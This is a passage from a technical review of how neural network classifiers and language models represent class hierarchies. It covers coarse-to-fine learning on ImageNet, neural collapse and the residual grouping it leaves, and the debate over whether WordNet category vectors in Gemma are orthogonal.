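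| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 96.3% | 83.0% | 88% | 44% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.6% | 97.1% | 86.3% | 88% | 44% |
| MobileNet-V3 | 75.6% | 97.2% | 86.3% | 89% | 44% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first three. ResNet-50 gets the class wrong for 21% of images but the superclass wrong for only 2.3%, so 89% of its errors (18.7 of 21 points) stay inside the right superclass. With the random groups, 41% do (8.6 of 21 points). If wrong answers were spread evenly over all classes, the expected share would be 0.522² + 0.398² + 0.08², or 44%. The random groups' share is therefore close to chance, and the doubling to 89% is due to WordNet's grouping. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* reports a higher figure, with more than 98% of errors inside two blocks, but it found those blocks by sorting the classes by similarity.

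ResNet-18 makes 44% more class errors than ResNet-50 and 61% more superclass errors. Since the larger network's advantage is greater on the coarse task, coarse distinctions are not simply easy ones that any network gets right.

The result does not depend on the choice of three superclasses. Malashin and colleagues repeated the test on images of animals only, with groups taken from successively lower levels of WordNet. These are the numbers of epochs ResNet-50 needed to reach 95% of its best accuracy:

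| Number of animal groups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs for real groups | 6 | 12 | 13 | 20 | 25 | 48 |
| Epochs for random groups | 46 | 96 | 105 | 109 | 114 | 114 |

The network reaches the threshold later for finer groups, as expected if it learns progressively finer distinctions. With 72 superclasses taken from a single level of WordNet without merging, it takes 31 epochs for the real groups and 114 for the random ones. This rules out the researchers' method of merging categories as the cause of the effect.

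The contrast between 6 and 64 epochs still makes the lead look larger than it is. For the real superclasses, 95% of the best accuracy is 92.8%, which leaves an error rate of 7.2%, about three times the final 2.3%. For the random groups, the threshold is 83.2%, and the error rate of 16.8% is only about a third above its final value. A threshold based on the remaining error would be harder to reach for the real superclasses. Malashin and colleagues also plot the error relative to its final value. On this measure, the superclass error has further to fall in the first 10 to 20 epochs, and afterwards the curves for superclasses, random groups and single classes are similar. Most of the progress on superclasses comes early, but the network keeps improving on them for as long as it improves on single classes.

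### The same order in distances and in other data

The activations show a similar early change. In the top layers of ResNet-50, the correlation with WordNet distances rises steeply in the first five epochs, peaks at about 0.6 around the middle of training, and then starts to fall. Distances in the linear example also group most strongly partway through training, when the coarse mode is far ahead of the fine ones. The pattern in ResNet-50 may have a different cause, since that network has ReLUs and a different loss.

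The effect is weaker on CIFAR-100, where a ResNet-18 reached 77% accuracy on the 100 classes. These classes are grouped into 20 superclasses of five, and accuracy on the superclasses rose faster than accuracy on random groups of five. The difference was clearest on the training images. Malashin and colleagues suggest that the effect is weaker because the superclasses are small and some of them, such as the two separate groups of vehicles, are not very distinct.

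They also tested a text classifier on DBPedia, a collection of encyclopaedia entries in 14 classes. The researchers grouped these into five superclasses, such as "work", which includes "album", "film" and "written work". They then trained BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, to predict the classes. Its final error was 0.67% for classes, 0.48% for random groups and 0.37% for real superclasses. About 45% of its errors therefore stayed within the real superclass, compared with 28% for the random groups. The gap in error between the two kinds of group appeared early in training. However, BERT already had information about the meaning of words, so this experiment shows the order in which a classifier learns to use existing activations, but not how a network first forms them.

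Language models may also learn general categories before particular cases. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports that abstract grammatical classes emerge before behaviour specific to individual words. In every training run, the model first learned whether a verb takes an object, then finer classes of verbs, then relative clauses. The training data and objective stayed the same throughout, so changes in them cannot explain this order. The paper does not determine how much the order depends on how often each construction occurs.

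*Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) challenges the inference from such curves to abstract categories, arguing that pure exemplar models, which store individual instances and no categories, can mimic abstraction-first learning. The same objection applies to images. A program that stored a few photographs of each class and labelled new photographs by their closest match would recognise a setter as a dog well before it could reliably identify the breed. Its superclass accuracy would rise first even though it had no internal feature for "dog". The early rise in a classifier's superclass accuracy is therefore good evidence about the order of learning but weak evidence that a unit or direction represents the superclass.

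### Why the coarse lead arises

The loss function trains the coarse distinction even though the labels are flat. For a photograph of an Irish setter, let P be the total probability the network gives to all breeds of dog. Then

−log p_setter = −log P − log(p_setter / P)

The first part is the loss for recognising a dog, and the second is the loss for picking the breed among dogs. With the logits of 5, 4 and 0 used earlier for setter, spaniel and fireboat, the total loss is 0.318, with 0.005 from the coarse distinction and 0.313 from the fine one.

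This identity explains how a network can learn superclasses from flat labels, but not why it learns them early. An untrained network that gives all 1,000 ImageNet classes equal probability has a loss of 6.91. Only 0.91 of this comes from choosing between artifacts, animals and others, so about 87% of the loss comes from distinctions within these groups. If a network reduced the largest part of its loss first, it would start with the fine distinctions.

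Malashin and colleagues attribute this order to shared features. Many classes of animal have fur or eyes, so the units that detect these are active for more images and train faster than units that detect the markings of one breed. This agrees with the linear theory, in which a contrast that involves many items tends to be a strong mode.

They also tested whether networks first learn the blurred, large-scale content of an image and can recognise a superclass from that alone. If so, blurring the images should do less harm early in training than late. They compared ResNet-50 at epochs 10 and 195, and ViT-B/16 at epochs 5 and 140. Neither network relied more on blurred content at the earlier epoch, for superclasses or for classes. The categories learned first are coarse in meaning or in shared parts, and recognising them does not seem to depend on seeing the image in less detail.

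### Whether early layers settle the superclass

*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* also claims that early layers handle the coarse groups. This is a stronger claim, because a network could learn coarse distinctions first and still compute them in its last layers. In AlexNet, the units in early layers had nearly settled after one or two epochs, at about the time the broad blocks appeared in the confusion matrix. The researchers then trained linear classifiers on individual layers and concluded that early layers separate broad groups almost as well as the output does. They give no figures for this comparison, so the difference in errors could be large.

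Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, found a coarse stage in the middle of a trained network. They passed 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes through ResNet-152 and looked for density peaks, regions of activation space where images crowd together. Without using the class labels, they identified points with a higher density than their neighbours and assigned every other image to the peak reached by moving towards denser points.

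| Part of ResNet-152 | Density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input | Two large peaks, for light and dark images |
| Layer 34 | One peak |
| Layers 97 to 142 | Two large peaks, mostly animals in one and mostly artifacts in the other |
| Layers 145 to 148 | Smaller peaks, such as spiders, insects, dogs, ships and four-wheeled vehicles |
| Layer 152 onwards | About one peak per class |

Doimo and colleagues measured how well the peaks match the categories with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. The score for animals and artifacts reaches 0.22 by layer 142, while the score for the 300 classes is still near 0. After that, the class score rises to 0.55, and the coarse score drops to 0 because many small peaks cannot match a division into two groups. The network still keeps the coarse distinction in the final layer, where the animal peaks are mostly on one side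 and the artifact peaks on the other.

This is a coarse-to-fine order across layers, but it starts nearly two-thirds of the way through the network. The coarse grouping is also far from complete, with a score of 0.22, when the classes begin to separate.

The linear probes of Malashin and colleagues show how incomplete it is. They trained probes on ten images per class and converted each predicted class into one of the three superclasses. In a fully trained ResNet-18, whose convolutional layers come in four stages, the superclass accuracies were:

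| Place in ResNet-18 | Superclass accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 73.2% |
| Stage 2 | 79.6% |
| Stage 3 | 87.7% |
| Stage 4 | 95.5% |
| Logits | 95.8% |

Always answering "artifact" would score 52%, so even the first stage carries some coarse information. But the last stage removes nearly two-thirds of the superclass errors, cutting the error rate from 12.3% after stage 3 to 4.5% after stage 4. Probes trained directly on the three superclasses did slightly worse at every stage, so the finer class labels were not lowering the probes' superclass accuracy. ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 show the same pattern. On this evidence, the early layers of these networks do not fully determine the superclass.

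Most of the apparent conflict arises because density peaks and probes measure different things. The peaks show which division dominates the arrangement of the images, while a probe shows how accurately a linear classifier can recover a given division. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) applies both methods to ResNet-152 and a vision transformer. In ResNet-152, probe accuracy on the 300 classes keeps improving until the end of the network. The density method also identifies a layer that the probe curves do not reveal, where the grouping into animals and objects is clearest and has not yet split into finer groups.

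Averaging over images can also make a layer look more settled than it is. When Malashin and colleagues measured distances between class means in ResNet-50, the third stage and the logits both had a correlation of 0.62 with WordNet. When they used individual images, the correlation was 0.56 at the third stage and 0.60 at the logits. A class mean cancels out much of the variation between photographs, so the mean for setters can be near the mean for spaniels while many of the individual setter photographs, which the probes have to classify, are still among the artifacts.

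Early layers can get better at coarse distinctions if they are trained to make them. In a Forward-Forward network, each layer trains on its own objective instead of receiving corrections from the output. *HCL-FF* (2026) trains the early layers of such a network to separate coarse groups of CIFAR-10 classes and the later layers to separate finer ones. In two comparison networks, the early layers are trained to separate all ten classes at once. These layers are sometimes better at distinguishing the individual classes but worse at distinguishing the coarse groups.

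*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* reports a similar change to AlexNet. Extra branches, used only during training, made the first layer sort images into three broad groups and later layers sort them into more groups. The network's top answer was then wrong for 34.3% of images, down from 42.6%. The branches also send corrections directly to the early layers, which can speed up training whatever the targets are. Training the branches on random groups of the same sizes would separate this effect from the benefit of the hierarchy.

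## How much grouping remains when training ends

In ResNet-50, agreement with WordNet peaks around the middle of training and then starts to fall, so longer training might erase the grouping completely. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied classifiers that continue training after they label their training images correctly. These networks tend towards neural collapse, in which the activations for each class shrink to a single point, the class mean, and all the class means are equally far apart. An Irish setter is then as far from a Sussex spaniel as from a fireboat, so the class means contain no hierarchy.

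Trained classifiers still confuse setters mostly with other dogs. Either the collapse is incomplete, or it does not extend to the new images researchers use to measure errors. Good evidence supports both explanations.

### Four signs of collapse

Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They trained 480 networks with different learning rates and analysed the one with the lowest test error for each architecture and dataset. Training lasted 300 epochs for ImageNet and 350 for the other datasets, well beyond the point where the networks labelled nearly all their training images correctly. The loss is still above zero at that point because the correct class has a probability below 1, so the weights keep changing. Four things happen in this terminal phase:

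- **Variability collapse:** the activation vectors of all training images in a class converge to the class mean.
- **Equal spacing:** the centred class means (each class mean minus the average of all of them) approach equal lengths and equal angles, with the angles as large as they can be for all pairs at once.
- **Alignment:** each class's weight vector comes to point in the same direction as its centred class mean.
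- **Nearest-mean decisions:** the network increasingly gives each image the class whose mean is closest to the image's activation vector.

Papyan and colleagues also proved that alignment and nearest-mean decisions follow from variability collapse and equal spacing, provided the final weights are the best ones for the activations.

They measure variability collapse by

tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

C is the number of classes, Σ_W describes how images vary around their class means, and Σ_B describes how the class means vary around the overall mean. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which works like division but only in directions where the class means differ. The formula adds up the ratio of within-class to between-class variance over those directions only, then divides by C.

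### Equal distances leave no tree

The angle between the centred means follows from a short calculation. Let u₁, …, u_C be the centred means, scaled to length 1. They sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too. Expanding it gives C products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1, and C(C − 1) products of two different vectors, each equal to the common cosine:

0 = C + C(C − 1) cos θ, so cos θ = −1/(C − 1)

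| Number of classes | Cosine | Angle | Distance between two means of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.333 | 109.5° | 1.63 |
| 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° | 1.49 |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.06° | 1.41 |

The means of four collapsed classes form a regular tetrahedron, while those of 1,000 classes are almost perpendicular to one another. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that for C classes, this arrangement requires a last layer with at least C − 1 dimensions.

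Whenever the centred means have equal lengths, their average cosine is −1/(C − 1), whether or not the classes are grouped. In the earlier four-class example, the cosines are 0.6 for siblings and −0.8 for other pairs, and they average −1/3, as they would without grouping. Grouping therefore appears only as differences between pairs. With 1,000 classes, an average near zero is not evidence of training, since random directions in 2,000 dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero. The standard deviation of the cosines is more informative, and Papyan and colleagues found that it fell towards zero.

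If all distances are equal, hierarchical clustering has no closest pair to merge first, so the tree depends on the order in which the classes are listed. Every branch joins at the same height. The correlation with WordNet is undefined because the network's distances do not vary.

A real network only approaches this state, so small differences in distance can remain, and a correlation does not depend on their size. If siblings were 1.41 apart and all other pairs 1.42, the distances in the four-class example would still correlate perfectly with its taxonomy. Agreement with WordNet can therefore stay high after the grouping has become very weak.

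Alignment also removes the grouping from the logits. For an image at its class mean, every wrong class has the same logit and so the same probability. Cross-entropy training tends to produce this outcome because it most strongly lowers the logit of the most probable wrong class, which separates sibling classes until all wrong classes are equally probable.

### A model without images

Theorists explain collapse with a simplified model that replaces the hidden layers with free variables. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) lets the optimiser put each training image's activation vector anywhere, while it also adjusts the final weights. Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, write a version of the loss as

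(1/N) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | W, hᵢ) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖²

N is the number of images, yᵢ and hᵢ are the label and activation vector of image i, W contains the final weights, and H contains all the activation vectors. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other two penalise large weights and activations. Hong and Ling cite evidence that collapse does not occur without these penalties.

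The justification for the model is that a large enough network can compute almost any function, so it could place its activations wherever the loss is lowest. In this model, the lowest loss comes from a collapsed arrangement, because images with the same label have the same best position and nothing in the loss favours putting two particular classes closer together. *CÆNL* (2026) summarises a further result for this model: all other stationary points are saddles, from which the loss can still decrease, so there is no worse minimum where training could get stuck.

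The formula does not include the pixels, so shuffling the labels among the photographs would not change the shape of the best arrangement. The model shows that labels and loss are enough to produce collapse when activations can take any value, but it cannot show whether similarities between photographs remain in a network that has to compute its activations from pixels.

Even without images, equal spacing is not guaranteed. *CÆNL* also cites versions of the model with more layers, in which solutions with fewer dimensions have a lower loss than full collapse. Since equal spacing requires C − 1 dimensions, such a solution has to put some classes closer together than others. The resulting groups would not depend on what the classes look like.

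Hong and Ling also analyse a version without negative activations, as in a ReLU layer. At the lowest loss, the class means in this version are perpendicular before centring. Two non-negative class means are perpendicular only if no unit is active in both, so a fully collapsed layer of this kind has no unit that responds to both setters and spaniels, and therefore no unit for "dog".

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, observed a partial change in this direction. They trained networks with six fully connected hidden layers on four image datasets. Before training, 14% to 21% of the last layer's units were silent for all images of an average class. After training, 24% to 56% were, depending on the dataset, and most of the silent units were still active for other classes.

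### Ten classes under five labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether similarities between images survive in real networks. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five labels: "airplane and dog", "automobile and frog", "bird and horse", "cat and ship", and "deer and truck". They trained a ResNet-18 on these five labels alone. If the labels fully determined the network's representations, dogs and airplanes would end up at the same point.

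Yang and colleagues paired classes arbitrarily, merging those whose index numbers differed by five. Four of the five pairs combine an animal with a vehicle. They saw the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with randomly chosen pairs. Any remaining separation between dogs and airplanes must come from the photographs, because the two classes share a label.

By the usual measures, the network did collapse. For the five labels, the variability measure and a measure of deviation from equal spacing both fell towards zero. Yang and colleagues computed the spacing measure by scaling the table of dot products between centred means to a standard size and calculating its distance from the table for perfectly equal spacing. A score of 0 means the spacing is perfectly equal, and the earlier four-class example would score 0.76.

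To look inside the five labels, they computed a class-distance matrix for the ten original classes:

D_ij = average of ‖h − h′‖² over images h of class i and h′ of class j

The entries with i = j measure the spread within a class. On a heat map that shows small distances as dark, complete collapse would produce three equally dark diagonal lines. The central line compares each class with itself, and the two outer lines compare each class with the class it was merged with. If the images alone determined the activations, only the central line would be dark.

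The central line appeared first during training, and the outer lines appeared later, as images with the same label drew together. When the training error had reached zero, the central line was still darker than the outer lines, so dogs were closer to other dogs than to airplanes. The difference persisted when Yang and colleagues extended training to 1,000 epochs. The 10,000-epoch experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that even longer training might remove it.

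### Recovering the ten classes

A heat map shows that two classes differ but not how reliably individual images can be told apart. Yang and colleagues tested this with a procedure they call cluster-and-linear-probe:

1. Record the last-layer activations of the training images.
2. For each of the five labels, use t-SNE, an algorithm that keeps similar vectors close together, to place the images on a flat map.
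3. Split each map into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The ten clusters serve as new labels.
4. Train a linear probe to predict the new labels from the original activations.
5. Run the probe on the CIFAR-10 test images, and match clusters to true classes in whichever way gives the highest accuracy.

The probe classified more than 93% of test images correctly, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes. Before the final matching, the procedure uses only the activations, the five labels and the fact that each label covers two classes. The matching contributes little to this accuracy, because a probe that always identified the right label but guessed between its two classes would score about 51%, even with the most favourable matching.

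A t-SNE map alone would be weak evidence of grouping, since the algorithm can make slight differences look like clear gaps. But if the clusters existed only on the map, a probe could not use them to distinguish dogs from airplanes in new photographs.

### What a small difference can show

A probe can recover the classes within a label even when collapse scores are low. Suppose that airplanes and dogs share a label and that the label means are 1 apart. Along some direction, airplanes lie at 0.01 and dogs at −0.01, and individual images scatter by about 0.002 around these values. The variance within the label is then about a ten-thousandth of the squared distance between labels, which looks like collapse. But the gap between airplanes and dogs is ten times the scatter, so a probe can separate them almost perfectly by giving this direction a large weight.

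The variability measure can also miss larger differences. The means of five labels span only four dimensions, and the last layer of ResNet-18 has 512 units, so the measure excludes variation in the other 508 dimensions. If the final weights are aligned with the label means, that variation does not affect the logits either. A probe could then detect a difference between dogs and airplanes in those dimensions that has no effect on the network's choice among the five labels.

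Not every network preserves the distinction. DenseNet-121 gave similar results to ResNet-18, but in VGG-18 the three dark lines appeared at almost the same time and were about equally dark. Yang and colleagues have no explanation for this exception, but it shows that differences between the photographs are not enough to keep the ten classes separate. The architecture also affects how clearly the classes separate, as did the learning rate and weight decay in the other networks.

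The similarity of the merged classes matters too. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100. In one vehicle superclass, bicycles overlapped with motorcycles but were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped, while the other invertebrates in their superclass were easier to distinguish. When the researchers merged classes at random instead, the original classes separated much more clearly. These comparisons rely on t-SNE maps, so they are weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 result, but they suggest that classes under one label stay apart when their images look different enough.

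### Groups above the labels

A network can still represent dogs and airplanes separately when they share a label, as long as variability collapse is incomplete. Dog breeds with separate labels remain grouped as dogs only if the class means stay unequally spaced.

In another experiment, closer to this case, Yang and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels, making 20 in all. The two dog labels, for example, are an extreme case of sibling classes, since their photographs do not differ systematically. Early in training, the activations moved towards ten clusters instead of 20. At the end, activations for labels from the same original class were still closer to each other than to the rest, though the difference had shrunk. The labels contain no information about which classes were originally one, so this grouping must also come from the images.

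The spacing in other networks is also only approximately equal. In the fully connected networks of Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, the spacing measure fell from 0.70–1.27 before training to 0.19–0.27 at the end. Four classes in two pairs would score 0.19 if non-siblings were 11% farther apart than siblings, so a weak hierarchy can still produce a low score. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto did not test whether the remaining unevenness follows a hierarchy. They found that the patterns of correlation between units differed much more for some pairs of classes than for others, but much of that variation came from differences in the number of silent units.

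On ImageNet, whose classes can be compared with the WordNet hierarchy, Malashin and colleagues found only moderate collapse on the training images and none on the validation images. The WordNet grouping of the class centres weakened late in training, but some of it remained at the last epoch. Malashin and colleagues interpret collapse as the final step of a top-down division in which broad groups split into narrower ones until each cluster contains a single label. Some signs of collapse appeared earlier for superclasses than for individual classes, which fits this interpretation. On this interpretation, the late weakening is a step towards collapse, but training stops before the grouping disappears.

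### Training images and new images

Papyan and colleagues measured variability collapse, equal spacing and alignment on training images. They used test images only to measure nearest-mean decisions, which do not require collapsed activations. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the activations of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 do not collapse on test images.

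A classifier that labels some new images of a class correctly and others incorrectly cannot have collapsed completely on those images. If all photographs of setters had the same activation vector, the network would give them all the same label, and its accuracy on setters would be 100% or 0%. A ResNet-50 with 79% accuracy cannot have collapsed completely on the images used to count its errors, so its grouped errors are compatible with collapse on the training images.

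Yang and colleagues cite work by Galanti and colleagues, which found that collapse does carry over to test images and even to new classes. The disagreement may be partly about degree, since test images can move closer to their class means without reaching them.

The ImageNet networks that Papyan and colleagues studied were also far less accurate than that ResNet-50. They trained without data augmentation (random changes such as cropping or flipping), which makes it easier to fit every training image. Accuracy on new images did not always benefit from the terminal phase:

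| ImageNet network | Test accuracy when training error first reached zero | Test accuracy at the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 47.3% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 65.4% | 64.5% |
| DenseNet-201 | 65.0% | 62.4% |

The median change across the seven datasets was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* describes several settings where more collapse on the training images goes with worse results on new images or tasks. A network can therefore lose grouping on its training images without getting better at classifying new ones.

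### Theory that includes the data

More recent theory puts the inputs back into the model. Hong and Ling show that for a ReLU network with two layers of weights, whether the arrangement with the lowest loss is collapsed depends on the dimension of the data, the number of examples and the signal-to-noise ratio, not on the number of hidden units. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the distance between classes with the variation inside them. With three layers of weights, the arrangement with the lowest loss is collapsed whenever the first layer is wide enough. These results do not establish that training reaches the lowest loss. Hong and Ling also show that a collapsed network can perform badly on new data if the signal-to-noise ratio is too low.

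Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, prove that training a three-layer network converges to solutions with variability collapse and a small training loss. When the classes are well separated in the data, the loss on new data can also vanish. Their analysis does not cover the spacing of the class means, so it does not rule out a hierarchy among them.

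Yang and colleagues prove a result for a setting closer to their own experiment, where the inputs come from four separate clusters and each of two labels covers two of them. After a certain number of training steps, a network with one hidden layer places inputs from the same cluster much closer together than inputs from different clusters with the same label. The proof requires fixed output weights, a simplified loss and far more input dimensions than training examples. It also covers a limited number of steps, so it explains how structure in the data can enter the hidden layer but not whether further training would remove it. In their simulations of a similar network, two clusters with the same label stayed apart only if they were different enough in the input.

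## Parent and child categories as directions in activation space

Distances between class means show which classes are close together, but they don't give a vector for the superclass itself. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) propose that such vectors exist, and that each is orthogonal (perpendicular) to the difference between a subclass's vector and the superclass's vector. For example, the vector for "animal" would be orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "dog" and "animal".

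The four-class example used earlier has this geometry. The average of cat (1, 0.5, 0) and dog (1, −0.5, 0) is (1, 0, 0), which can serve as the animal vector. Dog minus animal is (0, −0.5, 0), and its dot product with the animal vector is 0. Moving an activation vector along (1, 0, 0) raises the flat classifier's logits for cat and dog equally, so "animal" becomes more probable while the ratio of cat's probability to dog's stays the same.

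### A next-word predictor as a classifier

Park and colleagues tested their proposal on language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Gemma-2B, their main model, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, and each token is in effect a class. The model turns a text x into a last-layer activation vector λ(x) with 2,048 numbers. Each token y has its own weight vector γ(y), known as its unembedding, and its logit is

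z_y = λ(x) · γ(y)

Softmax then gives the probabilities, as in the last step of an image classifier but without the biases. A category such as "mammal" is a set of tokens ("dog", "cats", "Tiger" and so on), so it corresponds to a superclass.

By definition, adding a category's vector to λ(x) makes the category's words more probable without changing their probabilities relative to one another. Adding it also doesn't change any concept that can vary independently, such as whether the output is in French or English.

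Adding a vector ℓ to λ(x) changes the difference between two logits by ℓ · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), regardless of the text. For this change to be zero for every pair of animals, all animal words, such as "cat" and "dog", must have the same dot product with ℓ. Words outside the category must also share a single value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. Park and colleagues expect real models to satisfy these conditions only approximately.

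### The inner product and the theorem

A model's predictions do not determine the angles between its unembeddings. Multiplying every γ(y) by an invertible matrix A, and every λ(x) by the transposed inverse of A, leaves all the logits unchanged but can turn a right angle into almost any other angle. A claim about right angles therefore needs a reason for measuring them in one set of coordinates. Park and colleagues use whitening:

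g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean(γ))

Whitening subtracts the average unembedding and rescales the space so that the vocabulary has a variance of 1 in every direction. In earlier work, they argued for an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal, and they use whitening to estimate it. When they centred the unembeddings but did not whiten them, the cosines were no longer close to zero.

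Their theorem assumes that exact vectors exist for all the categories involved and that the inner product has this property. Four right angles follow:

- "animal" is orthogonal to "dog" minus "animal"
- "animal" is orthogonal to "bird" minus "mammal"
- "animal" minus "plant" is orthogonal to "bird" minus "mammal"
- "mammal" minus "animal" is orthogonal to "dog" minus "mammal"

The proof of the first result treats "dog" minus "animal" as the vector for being a dog rather than some other animal. Adding the animal vector must not affect the choice between dogs and other animals, so the difference vector must be orthogonal to the animal vector under this inner product. The theorem describes the geometry that perfect vectors would have. Experiments are needed to tell whether training produces anything close to them.

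The vectors for sibling categories should also form a simplex, which is a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent shape in higher dimensions. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, moving along it could not make "fish" more probable without changing the ratio between the probabilities of "mammal" and "bird". A model that can give k mutually exclusive categories any mixture of probabilities therefore needs k vectors that form a simplex of k − 1 dimensions. This simplex need not be regular, unlike the equal-angle arrangement in neural collapse.

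### Estimating the vectors from WordNet

Park and colleagues took every WordNet category with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which gave 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. Each category includes all the words in its descendant categories, along with their plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms.

They estimated the vectors with a variant of linear discriminant analysis. The method averages a category's whitened word vectors and gives less weight to directions in which those words differ. Along the resulting direction, the category's words have similar values and lie far from the rest of the vocabulary. They then scaled each vector so that the category's average word gets a score of 1.

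This method can fit almost any list of words, as can a linear probe on a wide layer. Park and colleagues therefore estimated each vector from 70% of the words and scored the remaining 30%. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. This is good evidence that words in a WordNet category share a direction.

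The cosine between each parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors was close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy, as the theorem predicts. Verbs in Gemma-2B and nouns in a second model, LLaMA-3-8B, gave similar results.

### Random categories with the same geometry

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that these right angles appear almost everywhere. They ran Park and colleagues' code on a dictionary of emotions and on five nonsense categories, each made of about a hundred unrelated objects. They also replaced the trained unembeddings with random ones. Because the plots looked much the same in every case, they conclude that the geometry follows from whitening and the large number of dimensions.

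The more dimensions a space has, the closer two random vectors in it usually are to orthogonal. If we rotate a d-dimensional space so that the first of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1, so each square averages 1/d. Since the coordinates average zero, the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d.

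For d = 2,048, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.022, and about 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.044 and 0.044. A cosine of 0.02 between two of Gemma's category vectors is therefore not evidence that training made them orthogonal. The 593 noun categories form 175,528 pairs, so at least one pair would probably have a cosine as large as 0.1 in magnitude by chance.

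This calculation does not explain why "animal" is at a right angle to "dog" minus "animal", because the difference contains the animal vector. If the parent and child vectors are unrelated and equal in length, (child − parent) · parent is about −‖parent‖², and the cosine is about −1/√2, or −0.71. Park and colleagues tried randomly chosen parents as a control and got cosines far from 0, which they took as evidence that high-dimensional geometry was not the cause. But unrelated random vectors would have given the same result, so the right angle could still come from the words that parent and child share.

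Those shared words are enough to produce a right angle. Suppose a parent category has N words whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and a child category has n of the same words. Let each category's vector be the average of its words. Then

child · parent = n × 1/(nN) = 1/N

parent · parent = N × 1/N² = 1/N

Child · parent equals parent · parent, so (child − parent) · parent is 0, whichever words the categories contain. Golechha and colleagues give an example with six tokens, a to f, where a, b and c are "bleggs" and a is also a "lant". They write the blegg vector as the sum of its three token vectors, which gives 1 − 3 = −2 instead of the 0 they state. Park and colleagues' scaling gives the average instead of the sum, which makes the result 0 and Golechha and colleagues' conclusion correct.

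The emotions are a weaker counterexample because the result agrees with Park and colleagues' theory. Golechha and colleagues find that the vectors for joy and sadness are orthogonal, and argue that they should point in opposite directions because the emotions are opposites. But on Park and colleagues' definition, any word outside "sadness", including words for joy, should score 0 on the sadness vector. The result may still count against that definition.

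### Results that differ from a random baseline

The final version of Park and colleagues' paper (February 2025) addresses the problem of shared words, though it does not cite the objection. When they estimated the vectors from all the words, the right angles persisted even after they shuffled the unembeddings, and an appendix derives this from set inclusion much as above. They then drew a separate 70% sample for each category, so that a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. The cosines for the real unembeddings stayed near 0, while those for the shuffled ones fell to about −0.2.

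The −0.2 comes from averaging random vectors. Sampling 70% of the words leaves child · parent at about 1/N but raises parent · parent to 1/(0.7N). The expected cosine is −0.24 if the child has half of its parent's words and −0.16 if it has a quarter. Real categories avoid this drop because their words share a large component, so leaving out 30% of them hardly changes the average. Like the test on held-out words, the control therefore shows that the categories are real groups, but it is weaker evidence that the right angles mean anything more.

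| Result in Gemma-2B | Random or shuffled comparison | Different from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out words score near 1 on their category | Near 0 | Yes |
| Cosines between siblings reflect their closeness in WordNet | Siblings nearly orthogonal | Yes |
| Right angles, vectors estimated from all words | Right angles | No |
| Right angles, separate 70% samples | Cosine of about −0.2 | Yes |
| Sibling categories form a simplex | Nonsense categories do too | No |

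The simplex result is nearly trivial in a space this large. Any three points that are not on a line form a triangle, and a random set of up to 2,049 points in 2,048 dimensions will almost certainly form a simplex.

Park and colleagues also report an intervention. They added the contrast between two parent categories, scaled to length 1, to λ(x) and recorded the change in logit differences between pairs of words. These are the means and standard deviations:

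| Contrast added | Change for words from these two categories | Child contrast | Change for words from the child categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The child contrasts barely change on average, as the theory requires, but a random direction would also give an average change near zero. Whitening gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 in every direction, so the difference between two random words along a random direction has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Individual pairs also change considerably, since a change of 1.2 in a logit difference multiplies the odds by more than three.

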